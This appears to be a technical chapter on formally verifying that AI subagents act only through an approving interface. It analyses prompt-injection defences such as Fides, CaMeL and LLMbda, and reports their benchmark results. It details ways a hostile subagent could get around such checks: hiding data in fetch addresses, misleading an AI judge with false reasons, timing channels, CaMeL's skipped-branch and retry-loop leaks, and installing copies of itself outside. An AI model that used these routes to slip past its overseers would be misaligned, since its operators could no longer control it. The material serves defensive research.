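A subagent can leak data even by reading a web page, because it fetches the page by sending a request to a server and can hide stolen data in the address. The fetch is therefore an action of S that changes what W observes, so it has to go through I. The arrow W ↝ S allows S to read directly only if reading leaves no trace in W, as when S reads a local copy of a page.

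The arrows among S, I and W in this table do not change what IP-security requires for W. The intransitive purge for W always keeps the actions of W and I, and it keeps an action of S if and only if I acts after it.

TA-security depends on whether the policy has arrows from the world W back to the subagent S or the interface I. Suppose S asks to publish a file, somebody in W then edits the file, and the interface I approves the request. If the system publishes the file as it stood when S asked, W can tell whether the request came before or after the edit. With no arrow from W to S or I, neither S nor I could have known this order, so the system is not TA-secure. Adding W ↝ I makes it TA-secure, because the interface could then have known about both events.

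The report to the parent needs the most care because, if P may act on W directly, S ↝ P ↝ W is a second route, and S can try to get P to take actions that the interface I has blocked. Developers can close this route by making P act through I too, or they can count P as part of W, so that S's reports also have to pass through I.

### Stopping the interface

IP-security implies that operators can cut off a subagent by stopping its interface. Let β be a run that ends with I's last action, and let γ be whatever S and W do afterwards. As one goes backwards through γ, the set of sources for W contains only W, so the purge deletes every action of S. I joins the set at its last action, and the purge keeps everything before that. Writing γ′ for γ without S's actions, we get

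ipurge(βγ, W) = βγ′, and therefore obs(s₀·βγ, W) = obs(s₀·βγ′, W).

So nothing the subagent does after the interface's last action can affect the world. Operators do not need to find the subagent's process or get its cooperation. The other four definitions give the same guarantee because they imply IP-security.

The guarantee requires the interface I to stop acting completely. Even a refusal or a routine status check is an action of I, and it makes the purge keep everything S did before it.

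In practice, operators would use a stop command. The model allows every action in every state, so domain I could still act after the command, and engineers have to prove that these actions leave the state unchanged. Removing them from the run then doesn't change what W observes, and the argument above applies.

IP-security does not prevent delayed effects of S's earlier actions. Suppose S requests a bank transfer for midnight, I approves it, and operators stop I at ten o'clock. The purge keeps the request because I approved it afterward, so the transfer may still go through. If S got permission to install a program on an outside server, that program is now part of W, and the policy lets W influence itself. This holds even if the program is a copy of S.

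A refused request can have delayed effects too, as with Roscoe and Goldsmith's bypass that waits for the guard.

Developers can reduce the problem by having the interface hold all scheduled work and perform each item as a new action when it is due. Stopping I then also stops the transfer. This doesn't help with programs already running elsewhere, so those need to be considered before approval.

### One approval, two requests

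A small system shows how the definitions differ. S can file request r1, to send a client the weekly report, and request r2, to send the client list to an outside address. I has one action, a, which approves r1. The bits q1 and q2 record which requests S has filed, and W observes the bits e1 and e2, which record which requests the system has carried out. All four bits start at 0.

In the correct system, a copies q1 into e1. In the faulty system, a also copies q2 into e2, so approving r1 releases both requests. After the run r1 a, W observes 10 in both systems. After r1 r2 a, W observes 10 in the correct system but 11 in the faulty one.

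The faulty system satisfies IP-security. The purge for W keeps r2 because a comes after it, so the two runs have different purges and W is allowed to observe different things in them. The system also satisfies TA-security, because the message that I sends with a contains everything I could have received, including r2.

Whether the system is TO-secure depends on what I has observed. If I observes only q1, its view before action a is "0 1" in both runs. The value of *to* for W is then (00, 0 1, a) in both runs, but W's observations differ, so the system fails. If I observes both bits, its views are "00 10" and "00 10 11", and the system passes. TO-security therefore permits the release of r2 if I has observed it, even though I approved only r1. ITO-security also permits the release if I first learns of r2 from a receipt that action a returns.

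The faulty system violates P-security because both runs purge to a. But the correct system violates it too, because r1 a and a have the same purge and lead to different observations. For the system to satisfy P-security, the approval has to specify what is being approved. The action a becomes "send the client the weekly report", and the machine does this whether or not S asked. S's request is then only a suggestion, and what happens in W depends entirely on I's choice of action.

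| System | P | TO | ITO | TA | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, approval names its content | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct, approval refers to r1, which I sees | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty, I sees both requests | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty, I learns of r2 from the receipt | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty, I never sees r2 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

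The filters from *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* give the desired verdicts here. If the filter on the arrow from I to W returns r1 when I performs a and S has filed r1, and nothing otherwise, then W's record is the same after r1 a and r1 r2 a. The faulty system therefore fails, whatever I has seen. The correct system in which the approval refers to r1 passes.

Giving each kind of request its own domain would help only partly, as with files. A subagent remembers what it has done, so the policy needs arrows in both directions between the two domains. With those arrows, a system with a fault that releases r2 only when S filed it before r1 would still satisfy IP-security.

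### What an approval should contain

P-security is too strict for an automatic interface that computes its decisions inside the machine, but it suggests a good design rule. An approval should contain everything that determines the effect and refer to nothing the subagent can still change.

For example, suppose S asks to run build.sh, a script that S wrote. The approval "run build.sh" gives only the script's name, so S can rewrite the script after I has read it. W's observations then depend on S's later edits, so the system is not P-secure. The approval would have to include the full text of the script and of any other file that the script uses and S can change.

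A less demanding solution is to separate inspection from approval. Van der Meyden describes a downgrader with two actions, one that tests whether H has acted and another that passes this fact to L only if the test has already revealed it. That machine is TO-secure but not P-secure. An interface can similarly have an "inspect" action that copies the waiting requests into a list that S cannot change, and an "approve" action that carries out exactly that list. Anything S files between the two waits for the next inspection.

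The strength of the guarantee also depends on which actions the interface permits. As Moon and Varshney (2026) point out in *Containment Verification*, a short list of permitted actions supports a strong guarantee. If one of those actions is to run any command, the guarantee establishes little more than that the subagent had to use that action. The interface then has to check arbitrary programs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents.

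### An interface that approves everything

None of the five definitions requires I to refuse any request. If I reads each request and immediately approves it, the system can satisfy TO-security. It can even satisfy P-security if I names the content of every request. A developer could therefore prove that S acts only through the interface even though the interface blocks none of S's requests.

IP-security also forbids very little when approvals are frequent, as with the NiKOS scheduler. Between approvals, S still cannot affect W, and operators can cut S off by stopping I, but neither benefit requires I to have any judgement.

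Developers need a filter or a separate specification of the interface to limit what gets through. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* notes that an operating system or network can sometimes enforce a filter, but that the trusted component sending the information usually does this. For example, a firewall can block all but three addresses, but it normally cannot detect whether an email to one of those addresses contains a trade secret.

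### A subagent that persuades the interface

If a person or a language model makes I's decisions, S may be able to win approval by giving false reasons. This is not a violation under any definition, and neither is the Starlight user's typing a code into the wrong window.

One remedy is to split the interface I into a judge J, which makes decisions, and a gate G, a small program that carries them out. The policy becomes S ↝ J ↝ G ↝ W. A system that satisfies this policy also satisfies S ↝ I ↝ W, by van der Meyden's refinement theorem. Engineers can then verify G without predicting how J will respond to every argument.

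The filter on the arrow from G to W limits the damage if J makes a mistake. Suppose G carries out at most ten payments per task, each of at most $100. The subagent can then cause losses of at most $1,000 per task through payments, even if it persuades J every time. This holds only if J cannot change the limits, so the policy should not leave them to J.

A filter on the arrow from S to J can make it harder for S to persuade J. If S has to fill in a form with 20 possible actions and 50 possible recipients, it can send only 1,000 different requests, or about ten bits each, and it can't add a paragraph of reasons. However, J may need those reasons to recognise that an unusual request is legitimate.

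### Two subagents

Sharing the interface I between two subagents, S1 and S2, weakens the guarantees. If I returns results to both, the policy contains S1 ↝ I ↝ S2, so IP-security allows S2 to learn everything S1 did before I's latest action. The faulty approval also becomes more serious if r1 comes from S1 and r2 from S2, because approving one subagent's request can release the other's.

Operators also can't cut off S2 by having I stop dealing with it but continue to serve S1. Whenever I acts for S1, the purge keeps S2's earlier actions, including any that came after I last dealt with S2. The guarantee from stopping the interface holds only if I stops acting for everyone.

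Separate interfaces solve this. Under the policy S1 ↝ I1 ↝ W and S2 ↝ I2 ↝ W, S2 cannot affect W once I2 has stopped, even if I1 keeps working. This holds only if S2 has no other route to W, such as sending messages to S1.

If the subagents have separate interfaces, TA-security restricts how they can use a common queue. Suppose both subagents request the last ticket for a concert, and the system gives it to whichever asked first. As with the laboratories' register, W can then work out the order of the requests, which neither I1 nor I2 could know. IP-security allows this, but TA-security forbids it. Developers can instead give the ticket to the subagent whose request was approved first, since W is allowed to know which interface acted first. They could also add a domain that receives both requests and decides between them, but this would be a new shared intermediary.

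If subagents can start their own subagents, the model has to include those too, which raises the same difficulties as including any component created during a run.

### Channels missing from the model

A proof that S cannot directly influence W applies to a real system only under the mediation assumption, which is that the model includes all of the system's channels. For AI agents, this assumption is often the hardest part of the argument to justify, because a subagent is a program running on a computer that has many other functions.

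Within the model, Rushby's access table can show that the subagent S cannot influence the world W directly. The mediation assumption is then that the table lists everything S can alter and everything W can observe. Temporary files, saved passwords, open network connections and logs are easy to forget. A developer who reads the subagent's log is part of W, so the log is a direct channel from S to W unless it passes through the interface I.

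Moon and Varshney state this assumption explicitly and call it "effect exclusivity". Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface. Their theorem does not cover effects that bypass the interface, such as direct file or network access, operating system faults and hardware failures. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, but sandboxes usually have no formal proof. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had existed for nearly a decade.

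The model also omits timing as a channel because it has no clocks, though people and computers in W do. If S can choose in which minute of an hour to file a request, and I approves it immediately, the time of the approval can carry almost six bits. Holding approvals until fixed times would reduce this but would slow the work.

Shared resources can leak too, as the tests on NiStar showed for memory and processor time. For example, a subagent might use up a shared allowance of requests to an online service, so that other users' requests fail. The access table shows this leak only if engineers list the allowance as a location.

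### Related proposals in AI alignment

Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed similar formal requirements. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary of a living system, and he hopes to apply the definition to AI containment, among other problems. Containment means that an AI system can interact with the outside world only through specific restricted channels.

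Critch divides the state of the world into the inside of the system V, the environment E, and a boundary between them. The boundary consists of an active part A, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls. Time passes in steps, and a prime marks the state at the next step. He measures leakage from the inside by its "exfiltration", which adds up or averages the following quantity over time:

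Mut((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

This is the mutual information between the current state of the inside and the state of the environment and passive boundary one step later, given the current state of everything except the inside. If it is zero, the inside can affect the environment only through the boundary. This closely resembles Rushby's weak step consistency, where W's next view may depend on the current views of I and W but on nothing else about S.

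Suppose that r2 is on the inside in the faulty system, where I has no access to it, and S files it with probability one half. I's approval of r1 then reveals to the environment whether S filed r2, so the exfiltration at that step is one bit. If r2 is instead part of the boundary, the exfiltration is zero. The measure therefore depends, like TO-security, on whether the interface has the information that reaches the environment.

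The measure can detect changes in probabilities that definitions based on possible outcomes miss, and it can tolerate small leaks. But its value depends on how the steps are combined, which Critch leaves open. If the one-bit leak is the only one in 100 steps, the maximum is one bit but the average is 0.01 bits. The value also depends on the probabilities assumed for different histories. If S has a secret network connection but doesn't use it in any history with positive probability, the connection adds nothing to the exfiltration. Noninterference considers every sequence of actions, including those in which S uses the connection, so it is the safer requirement for a subagent that might wait for an opportunity.

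Moon and Varshney instead check each effect as it leaves the interface. Their policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before an action, the action the AI requests, the resulting effect, and the state afterwards. They treat the AI as an arbitrary source of actions. Engineers prove that an abstract model of the interface obeys the policy for every sequence of requests, and that each step of the actual design corresponds to a permitted step of the model. The theorem then guarantees that every effect in the design obeys the policy.

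Moon and Varshney prove that the interface allows only permitted effects, but they assume that there is no route around it. A proof of intransitive noninterference shows that the model contains no such route, but leaves open what the interface should allow. Developers need both results. In the faulty system, releasing r2 would satisfy a policy that permits any email but violate one that requires a separate approval for each email.

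Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for much more in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The world model should cover all future effects that matter for the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. These effects would include the midnight transfer and the program on an outside server, which noninterference does not restrict once I has acted.

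ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple works, proposed in early 2024 to use AI to help build a "gatekeeper" of this kind. The gatekeeper would be an AI system that predicts the consequences of another agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits. ARIA originally planned to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers. It has since revised its thinking, partly because of the pace of AI progress.

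A gatekeeper's guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the world, and nobody has a complete model of how people, markets and other computers respond to an agent. A noninterference proof avoids this problem by assuming nothing about how W behaves. It needs an accurate model only of the platform, which is far smaller and under the developers' control, but it does not show whether an approved request will do harm.

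## What current AI agent systems prove about mediated action

The policy S ↝ I ↝ W lets a subagent influence the world only through an interface. Several recent agent systems have theorems relevant to this policy, but the systems were designed for a different threat, prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent should treat only as data, and the agent's language model obeys them. The theorems therefore concern which data may influence the agent's actions and which data those actions may reveal.

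These systems give data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or private. Anything computed from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, so a summary of a trusted note and an untrusted email is untrusted. Before the agent calls a tool, for example to send a message or make a payment, the system checks the call's labels against the tool's policy.

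Such labels work like clearances, and Rushby proved that clearances can express only transitive policies. A transitive policy that bars untrusted email from influencing a payment also bars it from doing so through an intermediary. But users want agents to pay bills that arrive by email, so the designers add steps that relax a label. "Endorsement" makes untrusted data trusted, and "declassification" makes private data public. These steps take the place of the downgrader, so the system's security depends heavily on what they let through.

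### Fides and its exception for private data

Fides is a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It runs a loop around a language model:

1. A program called the planner sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call.
3. Fides checks the labels on the call and runs it only if the policy allows.
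4. The tool's result goes back to the planner with its own label.

In a simple version of this loop, one untrusted email in the conversation makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planner's model requests the emails, passes the variable to a second model that has no tools, and sends the result to the colleague without seeing the emails or the summary. A hostile email can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another tool call. Simon Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

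Fides has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it, and any arguments that matter, are free of untrusted influence. The permitted-flow policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient may read it.

Fides guarantees noninterference for integrity, so untrusted data cannot affect the trusted part of what the agent does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that the noninterference theorem covers one agent loop. The tools can vary but the control structure is fixed.

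The guarantee for private data, called explicit secrecy, is weaker. Costa and colleagues define it by the effects of a run on the stored data. Let d₁ be the store at the start of the run, and let g be the function that describes what the run's tool calls did to the store. For every store d₂ with the same public data as d₁, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public data. The definition therefore compares the effects of the same calls on different secrets, but does not cover whether different secrets would have led to different calls.

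Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result and forwards a public web page about the disease to an outsider only if the result is positive. Forwarding the page has the same public effect whatever the test result is, so this agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But the outsider can infer the result from whether the page arrives. If the policy has no route from the test result to the outsider, all five definitions from P-security to IP-security forbid this leak.

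Costa and colleagues made this exception on purpose. They argue that full noninterference would in practice ban publicly visible tool calls after any call that might have read private data. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on smartphones, makes the same compromise.

In intransitive noninterference terms, the exception makes the planner an intermediary between private data and the outside world, and the theorem does not limit what the planner may reveal through its choices. An agent that chooses which of 32 public pages to forward can reveal five bits with each message. The integrity guarantee makes this less worrying, because an agent that no attacker controls is unlikely to send secrets in code. However, some tools require only the permitted-flow policy, and the planner may still call them after reading an injected instruction. An attacker could use that instruction to have the planner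 forward the page whose number encodes part of a password, and the call would pass the check because the page itself is public.

The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation, but language models usually sample their output. Treating the random draws as an additional input, like the domain Coin in a deterministic machine, would probably fix this.

### What the checks cost

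Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Attackers place instructions in the data that the agent reads, and the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | Fides, checks |
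|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack messaging | 93 | 20 | 48 |
| Average | 84 | 42 | 50 |

The checks halve the basic agent's average completion rate, and hiding data in variables recovers only part of the loss. In the travel setting, where the policy lets many tools run after the agent has read untrusted data, the variables only hinder the agent. A better model uses the variables more effectively. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

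Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against Fides. With checks, none succeeded against either. (These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo recorded as successes but that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.)

AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but the experiment didn't test whether a developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from would label the fields correctly.

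In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, but the amounts were trusted. In some runs the agent changed the password because an amount was large, without reading the description, and the policy allowed this. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could have caused the password change without violating the policy.

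### A leak through a branch that the program skips

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes the separation stricter. One model writes a program for the whole task before the agent has read any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks labels and checks each tool call. CaMeL has no soundness theorem like the one for Fides, and Garby and colleagues showed why it needs one by finding two leaks.

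The first uses two variables, tmp and rich, which both start out true and public. The customer's bank balance is secret. The program has three steps:

1. If the balance is above a threshold, set tmp to false.
2. If tmp is true, set rich to false.
3. If rich is true, send an email to an outsider.

| | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | tmp is false and secret | tmp is true and public |
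| After step 2 | rich is true and public | rich is false and public |
| Step 3 | email sent | no email |

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. When the balance is high, the program skips the change to `rich` in step 2, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value depends on the balance. The email therefore passes the check and reveals that the balance is high. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

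One remedy is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable because of a secret. Here it would stop at step 1 if the balance is high. An outsider who notices the stop still learns one bit, and most systems of this kind allow a leak of that size per run.

CaMeL's second leak can expose a whole secret if the system retries enough times. When a program fails, CaMeL prompts the model for another attempt, but the loop that does this is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. A hostile program can extract one bit of the secret per attempt, depending on whether the policy blocks it, and the loop can carry that bit to the next attempt.

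### A theorem for agents that write their own code

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language called LLMbda, in which the whole agent, including its retry loop, runs under label tracking. A program can send a message to a language model and run the response as code. It can also copy the current conversation to ask a side question and then discard the copy, or clear the conversation. The dual LLM pattern is one of the programs a developer can write with these operations.

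Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. A model's response and anything computed by code in it take the label of the conversation that produced the response. The interpreter stops a program from adding a message to a public conversation when the decision to add it depends on a secret.

The theorem for LLMbda concerns an observer at level m, who can see only data whose labels may flow to m. Garby and colleagues prove that if two starting points differ only in data this observer can't see, they lead to "compatible" probabilities for what the observer sees. This means that some distribution with a total of at most 100% gives each outcome at least as much probability as either starting point does. Requiring the probabilities to be equal would be too strict, because a secret may affect whether a run finishes.

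Suppose that with one secret the observer sees "yes" in 50% of runs and "no" in 30%, while the other 20% never finish. With a second secret, the observer sees "yes" in 60% and "no" in 40%. The two distributions are compatible, since the first secret's unfinished runs could have produced the extra 10% for each answer. If the second secret instead led to "yes" in 30% of runs and "no" in 60%, the two would be incompatible. A distribution that covered both would need at least 50% for "yes" and 60% for "no", which add up to more than 100%.

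Compatibility also limits the size of the leak. The statistical distance between two compatible distributions is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the compatible example, both the average and the distance are 10%. If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. The theorem therefore covers differences in probability, unlike the nondeterministic definitions of Engelhardt and colleagues. But if half of an agent's runs never finish, the bound alone allows a distance of up to 50%.

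The proof uses a modified interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes a dummy value. Skipping can only make more runs finish, so each visible outcome is at least as likely as under the real interpreter. The modified interpreter never uses data that the observer can't see, so it gives the same distribution for both starting points. That distribution is therefore an upper bound on both real ones, as compatibility requires.

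This holds for every LLMbda program that does not use endorsement, including programs that a model writes during the run. The proof does not assume that the model behaves well. Garby and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and also proved that their interpreter produces the probabilities that the theory assigns. The agents run on this same interpreter, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from the proved design.

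### Randori

To test whether LLMbda is practical, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The main obstacle was retrying failed programs. If a program fails after reading an untrusted file, the error message is untrusted, and so is any new program the model writes in response. Randori therefore runs the program first on artificial data, where every tool result counts as trusted, and runs it on the real data only if that succeeds.

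They also reran CaMeL on the same tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times without attacks, which makes 48 runs per model.

| Agent | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
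| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

With a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs and no attack succeeded. Removing endorsement reduced this to 30.

Randori completes about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off, although with only 16 different tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. It completes almost twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Randori has an advantage in this second comparison because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model endorse data. Even without endorsement, it does better than CaMeL with checks.

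The benchmark is a poor test of label checking, because CaMeL resisted more than 99% of the attacks even with its checks off. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Writing the program before reading any untrusted data is usually enough to stop those attacks. The theorem matters more for attacks missing from benchmarks, such as those that exploit the leaks Garby and colleagues found by studying CaMeL's interpreter.

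In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The agent did what the user asked and made the attacker's payment. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same untrusted file, so without endorsement the agent can't pay either.

### Who may remove a label

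Endorsement in LLMbda is an explicit instruction, so reviewers can find every place where a program uses it. Garby and colleagues split each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Their second theorem extends the first to programs that use endorsement, for an observer who can see data of every integrity level but not every secret. Endorsing data therefore cannot leak a secret, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted data.

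The second theorem does not limit how untrusted data can influence trusted actions, since endorsement exists to allow that influence. It also does not establish that the influence must pass through an endorsement, as an intransitive definition would. That guarantee depends on the rule for the endorsement instruction, which relabels only the value it is applied to. If a program endorses one email, a second email stays untrusted. IP-security does not capture this distinction when approving request r1 also releases r2. The distinction holds here because the interpreter provably follows its rules.

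A designer who wants to limit an attacker's influence has to build the limit into the program. In one example, an agent reads an untrusted email, asks a model to choose a category for it, and uses the category as the subject line of a reply. The program maps the model's answer to a fixed list of categories before endorsing it. With eight categories, the attacker controls at most three bits of the subject line and can't insert any other text.

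Fides has a similar mechanism, although Costa and colleagues did not use it in their tests. The planner can send the second model a query that allows only "yes" or "no", or a choice from a list, and the label on the answer records this restriction. A policy may then accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted data, because a yes-or-no answer lets an attacker pass at most one bit to the planner.

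That limit applies to each answer separately. Fides combines labels by taking the less restrictive of the two data types, so two yes-or-no answers combined still have the yes-or-no type. After twenty such questions about a hostile email, the attacker has picked one of over a million combinations of answers, but the conversation has the same label as after one question. As with the shop's card numbers, the policy has to include a count of what it has already let through.

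In Randori, the model that writes the program decides what to endorse before the agent reads any real data, so a hostile file cannot influence that decision. But this also means that the model endorses text it has never seen. A judge reviewing the text during the task could notice a suspicious bill, though a false explanation could mislead it.

A system can also ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), presents Prudentia, a version of Fides in which the model knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse a variable before reading it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls.

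Endorsing the email once also permits more than approving each call. If the email hides an eleventh instruction, a user who approves calls one by one sees a request for an eleventh call, but a user who has endorsed the email sees no further request, because the whole email is now trusted. Endorsing an email resembles approving "run build.sh", which names a script without including its text, except that the email's contents can no longer change. Approving a call is closer to approving a stated effect. For private data, Kolluri and colleagues used only approval of individual calls and left out general declassification, arguing that whether it is right to release something depends heavily on the situation.

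Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons exaggerate how much checks limit agents. Checks reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but those comparisons allow the checked agent no human help and let the unchecked agent do anything. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask people to approve actions with serious consequences, so Kolluri and colleagues count how often each agent has to ask. Just adding labels to a basic agent reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia reduced requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with Fides, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help.

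These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user always agrees. They measure how much of the user's time each agent takes, but not how well users recognise a hostile email. Fewer requests might also make people more careful with each one, but this experiment could not detect that.

### What the theorems assume about the platform

Every theorem here relies on the mediation assumption, which is that the real platform has no channels beyond those in the model. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so developers have good reason to check this assumption separately.

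The formal model of Fides gives the planner no route to the world except querying the language model, calling a tool or giving the user a final answer. In a real system, the surrounding application decides whether to carry out a requested tool call, so developers can put the check there. Costa and colleagues leave out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

The tools are harder to account for. For each tool f, the developer lists the data f may read and the data it may write. Fides then labels everything f writes with a combination of the labels of everything f read. These lists serve the same purpose as the sets observe(u) and alter(u) in Rushby's access table, and they fail in the same way if they are incomplete. Suppose a search tool also logs each query, but the developer omits the log from the list of data the tool may write. If the agent searches for something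 private, another tool can later read that query from the log, labeled public.

Complete lists for a tool that runs any command on the computer would have to include almost everything. One call could then make nearly all the data on the machine private and untrusted, and few later calls would pass the checks. Fides therefore works best with narrow tools. Microsoft has since added Fides to a product for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, May 2026), so the accuracy of these lists now depends on many outside developers.

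LLMbda avoids the problem in its tests by simulating the outside world within the program. All eleven of Randori's banking tools are functions written in LLMbda, and the program passes the bank account and files from one step to the next as values. Only these functions can change the simulated bank. Garby and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: their theory assumes that all data sources are in the program. A real bank would require connecting code outside the language, and somebody would have to show that this code has no other effects and labels its results correctly.

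The language model is also outside the program. The theory assumes that its response probabilities depend only on the conversation it receives. If the company running the model gave it access to earlier conversations, text from a hostile email could pass from a side conversation into a trusted one, even though the program had discarded its copy. Label tracking would not detect this transfer, because it would happen on the company's servers.

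LLMbda's theorem allows a blocked run to reveal something about a secret. If an operator's script restarts blocked runs and passes information about the block to the next run, this retry loop outside the program recreates CaMeL's second leak, even though the interpreter is correct.

These systems also differ in how far they trust the model that plans the task. In Fides, Costa and colleagues assume that the planner is trustworthy but may make mistakes. The trusted-action policy does not restrict the planner until it has read something untrusted, so a hostile planner could make harmful calls before then. Fides is therefore not a suitable interface for a subagent that might be hostile.

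LLMbda comes closer to what S ↝ I ↝ W requires. If the model cannot endorse data, even a completely hostile model can write only programs that obey the checks in the tools, provided that the developer has labelled the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. But a hostile model that can endorse data can relabel any untrusted data as trusted and pass it to a payment tool. To prevent this, the developer would have to reserve endorsement for code that the model cannot write. On the banking tasks, Randori completed about one-sixth fewer runs when the model could not endorse data.
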